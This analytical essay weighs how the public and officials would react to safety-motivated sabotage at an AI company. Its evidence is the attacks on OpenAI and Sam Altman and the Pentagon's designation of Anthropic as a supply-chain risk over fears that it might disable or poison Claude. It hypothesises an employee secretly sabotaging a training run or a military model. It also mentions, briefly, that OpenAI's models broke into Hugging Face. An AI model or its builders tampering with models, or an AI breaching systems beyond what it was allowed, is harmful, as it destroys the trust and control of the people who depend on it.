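No safety-motivated sabotage of a leading AI company is publicly known, so there is no direct evidence of how politicians and voters would react to it. The closest evidence is the reaction to two men who allegedly threatened or attacked OpenAI. Both men were outsiders, and both cases involved violence or the fear of it, so the cases do not show how a company would treat its own staff. They can only help show whether opponents and the public blame a whole movement for one person's actions.

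### The office lockdown of November 2025

Stop AI is a small protest group in San Francisco that wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its two founders previously belonged to PauseAI, a larger group that campaigns lawfully to halt the most advanced AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience.

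In November 2025, according to Stop AI, one of its founders assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds, and he renounced nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him and told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers. On 21 November members found his home unlocked and empty, and they also alerted security staff at the major AI companies.

That morning someone called 911 about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. OpenAI told employees to stay inside and to remove their badges when they left. A senior member of its security team said there was no sign of "active threat activity", and nobody at OpenAI was hurt. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. The man was still missing the following April.

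### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that early on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, they say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

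He was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning". The document argued for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). It also mentioned humanity's "impending extinction" by AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reported.

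He faces federal and state prosecutions, and the allegations in both remain unproven. The more serious federal charge, trying to destroy property with explosives, carries five to 20 years in prison. State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder and other felonies, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, Newsday reported. On 8 July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

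His lawyer says he was in acute psychosis at the time. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accuses prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder for political gain. The accused had followed debates about AI risk for about two years, and fear of AI could have determined whom he attacked even if psychosis explains why he attacked anyone.

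It is also unclear whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and who they thought might have helped him. If an accomplice came from a campaign group, that group would find it much harder to call him a lone individual, but no such link has been reported.

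Two shootings were confused with the firebombing. On 12 April police arrested two people for firing a gun near Altman's home, and a local newspaper reported a second attack on him, but OpenAI said the incident was unrelated to him. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recounts that a few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a new data centre. The councillor said he found a note reading "No data centers". Residents who oppose data centres mostly complain about electricity bills and noise, so fear of extinction can't explain all violence against AI projects.

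### The people who blamed "doomers"

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI, wrote that the doomers should "take a serious look at what they have helped incite". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Krishnan was speaking for an administration that had called Anthropic, a safety-minded company, a security risk. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, without saying whose.

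Within weeks of the attack, Altman had come to place some of the responsibility on The New Yorker and on Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. In a blog post on the day of the attack, he sympathised with people who dislike technology and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also called a critical New Yorker article about him "incendiary" and wondered whether the attack showed "the power of words and narratives", according to the NonZero Newsletter. Later that month, on Core Memory's podcast episode *The Great Reset at OpenAI*, he said that "doomerism" from other AI companies had not helped, and neither had "the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI", according to Index.vn's *Sam Altman criticizes Anthropic's Claude Mythos marketing as fear-based*. No published evidence suggests that the accused was influenced by the magazine or by Anthropic.

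Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* replied that AI executives had spread the same warnings themselves, partly as a sales tactic. The reply is strong because Altman has often said that AI could cause mass destruction, and if such warnings incite violence, it is hard to see why only those from critics would.

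Some commentators blamed the movement more crudely. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) claimed that "the AI doomers" had "begun visiting violence" upon technology companies and "hurling Molotov cocktails at CEOs", although there was only one defendant. The charge predated the firebombing. After the 2025 lockdown, Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* treated the missing founder as a warning about how people discuss AI risk.

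Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made the most reasonable version of the accusation. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence, but that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious people looking for a purpose. Tech Policy Press's *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* makes a similar argument and compares such fears with those of the Unabomber, who spent nearly 20 years sending bombs in the hope of destroying modern technology.

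The accused's document suggests that he feared human extinction. But a great many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, so the warnings can explain only a small part of what he did. It is also unclear what Weiss-Blatt would have people do if they sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone. They can choose calmer words, but to describe the danger they still have to say that AI may kill people.

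Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned Goldman against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring people's concerns breeds resentment, which sometimes leads to violence. By July, experts were also blaming the industry, according to a headline posted by George Washington University's Program on Extremism, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026).

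Most of the people who blamed the movement had opposed it, or competed with it for influence, before April 2026. The attack gave them a better argument. It is much harder to find anyone who had supported AI safety campaigners and publicly turned against them because of the attack.

### How the campaigners replied

PauseAI had to account for 34 messages that the accused had posted over two years on its Discord server, a chat forum open to anyone. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, that moderators had once warned him over an ambiguous one, and that he had never held a role in the group or attended its events. In one message, from December 2025, he wrote that "it's time to actually act". PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as usually happens after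 a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

PauseAI also argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because the alternative is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". That is plausible, but PauseAI has a reputation to defend and would be expected to say it, and the man accused of attacking Altman had joined the server.

Stop AI said the accused had joined its online forum months earlier, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting after members told him it would, though the rule may not have changed his views. KRDO reported that he had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing an insurance executive, with the hosts of an AI podcast.

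Other organisations quickly condemned the attack. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit and PauseAI's largest single funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, which encourages people to work on AI risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that arguments about such high stakes can be misread as justifying extreme acts. He wanted ongoing work to prevent radicalisation.

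Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI will quite likely kill everyone, went further in criticising his own side. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he asked campaigners to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they believe it, and said PauseAI should take the possible effects of its rhetoric more seriously. He defended plain statements about the danger, including the claim that building superintelligence would kill everyone. He also objected to Krishnan's remark, which he saw as a senior official's attempt to make such statements unsayable.

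According to Mowshowitz, some critics online told the campaigners that anyone who truly expected extinction would use violence, so those who condemned it must be cowards or frauds. This let the critics dismiss any campaigner who rejected violence, while a campaigner who accepted their argument would have been dangerous. No wording of a condemnation will satisfy people who argue like this, which limits how much any movement can do to protect its reputation after an attack.

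The groups changed less after the firebombing than they said, and mostly explained rules they already had. PauseAI US already made volunteers sign a nonviolence pledge and turned away protest signs with images such as blood. Stop AI had removed both founders in 2025, and its new leader had said it would offer more hope instead of only frightening people. That change followed the quarrel and the lockdown. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, which is a small sign of a chilling effect. But she also said that peaceful organising had become more important to her.

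### What the polls can tell

The best test of whether the public blamed AI safety campaigners would be a poll that asked the same question about them just before and just after 10 April 2026, but nobody seems to have published one. Polls about AI itself are a rougher test, since people who blamed the movement might take its warnings less seriously.

Worry about AI was widespread long before the attack. The Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, as ChatGPT became popular. The share was still 50 percent in June 2025. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up.

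Six months after the attack, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). The difference between this 64 percent and the earlier poll's 72 percent does not show that support fell, because the two polls asked different questions of different groups of people. They do rule out a collapse in support, since most Americans still agreed with the campaigners in the autumn of 2026.

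A smaller effect could easily have escaped notice. Two polls of 1,000 people each can't reliably detect a change of less than about four percentage points, and other events between April and October could have masked it. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article from July, lists mass layoffs, the spread of data centres and powerful hacking tools as reasons Americans were souring on AI. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that same month. If the firebombing reduced support for the movement by two points, these events could have increased it by several times as much.

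People can think that AI is developing too fast and still distrust the groups that want to pause it. In *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) attributed part of the public's hostility to the gap between what the industry believes it is building and what ordinary people think they are getting. Someone angry about a lost job has no particular reason to admire PauseAI, or to change their mind about AI because of a crime in San Francisco.

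Some members of the public approved of the attack. Mowshowitz was alarmed by Instagram comments cheering it on from people with no apparent interest in extinction risk. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has tracked a growing number of Americans who tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. A violent act therefore risks attracting admirers as well as bringing discredit. Recruitment also seems to have continued, since the Journal described young people leaving their careers to join think tanks, nonprofits and street protests against AI.

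### What officials did

The authorities treated the attack mainly as a crime by one man, and the charges were ordinary. The judge in the state case ordered him to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is ever released. The federal prosecutor said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that it was meant to change public policy. An FBI official promised not to tolerate threats against "our nation's innovation leaders", language that comes close to treating AI executives as national assets and could matter later.

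As of early December 2026, the attack does not appear to have led to any bill restricting AI safety groups, and no major funder is known to have dropped PauseAI because of it. Congress has not passed a law for AI companies comparable to the 2006 law protecting animal businesses. This is only weak evidence that the movement escaped harm, because quieter losses, such as a legislator canceling a meeting with a campaigner without giving a reason, would be hard to see.

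Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. When she landed, she had to answer questions about the accused, a man she said had little to do with her group. Attention that might have gone to PauseAI's proposals went to him instead, which hurt the group even if no voters changed their minds.

### Experiments on radical flanks

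An expert quoted by KRDO said it was "not unusual" for movements like this one to "produce a radical flank". Psychologists and sociologists have tested how such a flank affects the rest of a movement, and their findings look contradictory at first.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights, or against abortion or Donald Trump. Some read about moderate protests and others about extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six experiments, people who read about extreme acts supported the movement less. In five, they also supported the cause itself less, largely regardless of their political views. The later experiments suggested that this was because people saw the acts as immoral, felt less connected to the activists and stopped identifying with them.

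*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reached a more hopeful result, finding that a moderate group won more support when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence. The researchers ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Every participant read the same description of the moderate group, but the other group's tactics and aims varied. Radical aims alone did not increase support for the moderates. People identified more with the moderates when the other group was violent because the moderates looked less radical by comparison.

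These results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Feinberg and his colleagues asked about the movement that had done something extreme, whereas the 2022 team asked about a separate group that hadn't. A reader can think worse of arsonists and better of the lobbyists who disown them. But the second reaction depends on knowing that the groups are separate, which participants in the 2022 experiments were told. The experiments also left out the opponents who, in real life, would say the groups are really one.

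Evidence from outside the laboratory is just as mixed. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else might have affected both awareness and support. Friends of the Earth was also well known long before the protests, so people could easily tell the two groups apart.

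In Germany, climate activists began gluing themselves to roads in early 2022. The share of Germans who supported the climate movement fell from 68 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in 2023, according to the research organisation More in Common. Energy prices also soared in those years, and the government was fighting over a plan to replace gas boilers, so the protests don't explain the whole drop. Still, a halving of support is hard to reconcile with the idea that disruption is harmless. More in Common asked about the movement as a whole, so its question is closer to the 2020 experiments than to the British survey.

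The evidence on how violence affects support for a movement is clearer. *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'* (Muñoz and Anduiza, 2019) compares people interviewed before and after a riot that broke out in Barcelona in the middle of a survey. It estimates that the riot cut support for 15-M, an anti-austerity protest movement, by 12 percentage points. The movement's core supporters hardly changed their minds. If AI safety is similar, an attack would drive away many sympathetic bystanders but few committed members.

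No one seems to have published an experiment that tests these questions for AI safety groups, though one would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could describe an AI company's safety team to participants, tell some of them that one member had secretly sabotaged a training run, and ask everyone how much they trust the rest of the team.

### Would people tell a saboteur from the safety team?

In April 2026, the campaigners could distance themselves from the accused in several ways. PauseAI could cite the number of messages he had sent and say that he had never attended an event. PauseAI US could cite its public break with Stop AI's founders, and Stop AI could say that it had expelled one of those founders. Readers had to keep at least three names apart, including that of a man who belonged to none of the groups.

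A saboteur on a company's safety team would share an employer, a job title and probably most of her beliefs with her colleagues. She would have had access to the model because the company trusted the team. Her colleagues could condemn what she did, but confidentiality agreements might stop them from explaining how her work differed from theirs. The public would see them all as one group, and the 2020 experiments suggest that an extreme act does most harm to everyone associated with it when the public sees them that way.

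Spoiling a training run injures nobody, so people would probably find it less immoral than a firebombing, and some of the 64 percent who think AI is developing too fast might quietly approve. It would also help the team that most people have no opinion about safety teams and would soon forget the story.

Executives would remember it, and they decide who gets access to the next model. Krishnan could only criticise the "doomers" on social media, but a manager who drew the same conclusion could take a safety team off a project the same day. She wouldn't have to believe the others were guilty, because if she couldn't tell which of them might do the same thing, keeping them all out would seem cautious.

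Stop AI's conduct in 2025 suggests what might help a saboteur's innocent colleagues. After its founder allegedly assaulted a member, the group reported him to the police and the AI companies without waiting for anyone at those companies to be hurt, so its members could later prove they had opposed him when it was still awkward. Safety researchers who reported a colleague's plans would have similar proof, but they would have to know about the plans first, and a competent saboteur would hide them.

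## The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a sabotage risk

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for two purposes, and in early 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier whose products might endanger military systems. Nobody had sabotaged anything, but the government's response resembled that of a cautious manager who, after a real act of sabotage, might shut out everyone who shared the saboteur's beliefs.

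No official or court has shown that Anthropic interfered with a military system or planned to. The case shows how readily officials can come to fear sabotage from people with strong convictions about safety. It doesn't show how a government would respond to an insider who leaks or sabotages, because Anthropic's managers made the decision to refuse and did so openly, in contract negotiations.

### Two limits on military use

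The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. At first these limits didn't worry the Pentagon, which cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 gave it a contract worth up to $200 million.

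That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

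According to Fox News, the Pentagon denied wanting mass surveillance or weapons that operate without human involvement, but objected to a supplier setting the limits. That is reasonable, since voters can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a government. Michael also recalled a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which would hardly be practical during an operation.

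Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that this was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the contractor was Palantir. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working". But there is no evidence that the executive did more than ask, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

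On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei said publicly on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

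### "Defective altruism" and the black box

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and of wanting to "seize veto power" over military operations. He mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". He also told every company that did business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

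Many people who worry about AI have ties to effective altruism, and Hegseth presented its ideas as a cover for disloyalty. They might expect much the same accusation after a real act of sabotage. But he didn't mention human extinction or loss of control over AI, and the dispute was about who decides how the military uses a product.

Michael wrote the government's justification after the announcement, in a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March. He argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. He said the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which could contain hidden biases or ways for Anthropic to get in. He said the risk became unacceptable during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its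 terms, asked for a role in approving operations, questioned the operation abroad and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two laws. The following day Michael, who had just called Anthropic hostile, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Pentagon departments got 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under one of the laws have to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

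### Judge Lin finds no reason to expect sabotage

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The strongest evidence against Michael's memo concerned how Claude works, and the government offered nothing to contradict it. Once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it can't see what the military asks Claude, alter the model or switch it off. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

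The government's argument also kept changing. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, which left only their claim that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic.

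Judge Lin found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The law at issue, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She concluded that Congress had aimed it at covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. Anthropic's openness also suggests that it wasn't planning sabotage, since a supplier that meant to tamper with Claude secretly would have had good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet.

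She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had shown that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, so the government had to prove that it would have taken them anyway. It failed, partly because Anthropic's terms had included the two limits for two years before anyone called them a security risk. Officials had also since discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, in sensitive areas.

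Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. This was a prediction, but they work in the field and most had no obvious reason to help a competitor. Anthropic also heard from more than 100 worried business customers. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit rules that motive does not matter

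On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act covers what "any person" might do, not only an adversary. It lists sabotage and malicious tampering, but it also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" its function.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how much the decision depended on the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company manipulates its model by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but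 held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The two courts therefore disagreed less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or was about to, and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Lin emphasised that Anthropic cannot change a model after handing it over. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes every new version, and that the military can't keep using old ones that are "trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one such case, which Lin discussed, a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency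 to fix the problem.

The judges disagreed over free speech. The majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported that the same three judges had already called the refusal the "impetus" in April, when they declined to suspend the designation.

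Timing doesn't show which court was right, because Anthropic had both campaigned for AI safety for years and kept its two limits since 2024 without losing its contracts. Michael's memo supports Lin, because it lists Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons for the designation. The breadth of the punishment also supports Lin, because a refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth would forbid a defence contractor to use it for unrelated work. The government's lawyers conceded that he had no legal authority for that order. However, the appeals court reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, for which the refusal is a better explanation. Anthropic probably lost the Pentagon's business because of its refusal and suffered the wider punishment because it had argued in public.

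Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought verbs such as "sabotage" showed that Congress had deceptive, subversive acts in mind, and that the majority had treated an honest contractor as a security threat. Whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Whitford (2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

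Her reading seems better, because the majority's could cover almost any supplier whose product has limits that the Pentagon dislikes. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, as calling Claude "a fundamental black box". The same is true of every leading AI model, so it doesn't explain why only Anthropic was a risk. Lawfare, a website about national security law, granted in an early analysis that Claude raised some real concerns about reliability, but argued that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

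On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December no decision had been reported, and the label remained in force.

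### What a real saboteur would add

If an Anthropic employee had secretly damaged a version of Claude meant for the military because she thought the military should not have it, the government would have had the evidence of danger that Lin found missing. If the damaged model had also passed the Pentagon's tests, Anthropic would have lost its best technical defence. The sabotage would have mattered less in the D.C. Circuit, where the government won without proving any intention to do harm. But it would have weakened Henderson's objection that Anthropic had done nothing deceptive.

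The saboteur's employer would suffer first, even though it was also her victim. The 2018 law covers what "any person" might do to a product, which seems broad enough to include a supplier's own employee. A company that hires many safety-minded people would look especially vulnerable, and its government work would pass to less cautious competitors, which is close to the opposite of what she would want.

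If a safety-motivated leaker or saboteur worked for a company that had accepted the Pentagon's terms, officials might shift their suspicion from companies to individuals. A signed contract would no longer reassure them, and they would have a reason to ask what each supplier's staff believed. Hegseth's remarks about effective altruism suggest they might start with employees who support it.

The government's later behaviour gives some reason to doubt this prediction. Within weeks of calling Anthropic a threat, officials were discussing how to work with it on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use the model. The government evidently tolerates a supplier it distrusts when it wants the product badly enough. A company that caught a saboteur, reported her and repaired the damage might earn some trust. A real act of sabotage would greatly strengthen the case against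 the saboteur's employer, but its effect on safety-minded people at other companies would depend on how much the government needed them.

### Would governments take control anyway?

Governments have many reasons besides sabotage to treat AI as a security matter. The military already relied on Claude when the dispute began. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit weighed one company's finances against the military's access to "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth had threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to take control of its product, and neither threat depended on a rogue employee. Loyalty screening in the atomic era also began before the most damaging spies were exposed.

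A saboteur could still affect how soon a crackdown came and whom it hit. Lin faulted the government for acting without notice when nothing was urgent, but damage to a military model would give it an urgent reason to act. Officials who want control of AI can also choose whether to consult safety researchers, and sabotage by one of those researchers would make excluding them much easier to defend.

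Some people who fear AI would welcome more government control. Officials with security clearances can examine models that journalists are not allowed to see, and a government can order rival companies to slow down together. The Pentagon's testing of Claude is a small example of a check that Anthropic did not run or supervise.

Security officials may not want what safety advocates want. The Pentagon tested Claude for its own purposes and used its security powers to demand fewer restrictions. Anthropic warned the public about this and lost business across the government until Lin intervened. Closer government control would reduce the danger from AI only if the officials in charge took that danger seriously and let someone outside the chain of command check their work.

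### The leak in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a leak that leads to scrutiny and control. Kokotajlo is the former researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In the story, the leading American AI company finds signs in 2027 that its newest model is working against it, and an insider leaks a memo about this to The New York Times. The public, which had not known the model existed, is alarmed. Congress demands answers, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee the company.

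The committee must then decide whether to keep using the model. In the ending where it does, AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the ending where it slows down and brings in outside safety researchers, people survive, but a very small group ends up with enormous power. The same leak comes before both endings, so it forces powerful people to face the problem but doesn't ensure that they choose well.

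In the scenario, the backlash against safety-minded staff begins months before the leak. After China steals one of the company's models, the government requires security clearances for everyone who works on them. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety are sidelined or fired in case they become whistleblowers, but somebody still leaks the memo. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of what would happen. But Kokotajlo had worked at such a company, and he evidently found it plausible that safety-minded people would lose their jobs over fear of leaks before anyone had leaked.

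### Vetting the staff of AI companies

As of early December 2026, no publicly known rule requires AI company staff in general to hold security clearances. But before a company can do classified work, the government must clear its most senior managers, and each employee who handles classified material also needs a clearance. Google's agreement in April to supply models for classified networks probably means that more of its staff will need clearances. The wider checks for sensitive roles described by Gekker and colleagues are still only a proposal.

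Under the government's guidelines for granting clearances, in force since 2017, supporting sabotage against the United States counts against an applicant. So does deliberately mishandling protected information, which can include a company's trade secrets. The guidelines do not mention opinions about AI, but a researcher who had leaked documents from an AI company could be refused a clearance for mishandling protected information. Someone who had publicly defended the sabotage of a military supplier might also be refused one.

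An applicant who merely worries about AI should, in principle, get a security clearance. There is no public evidence that the government has refused anyone a clearance for such worries, though it seldom explains individual decisions publicly. The applicant might still be uneasy that a clearance gives so little protection, since Anthropic had one when Hegseth declared it a risk to national security.
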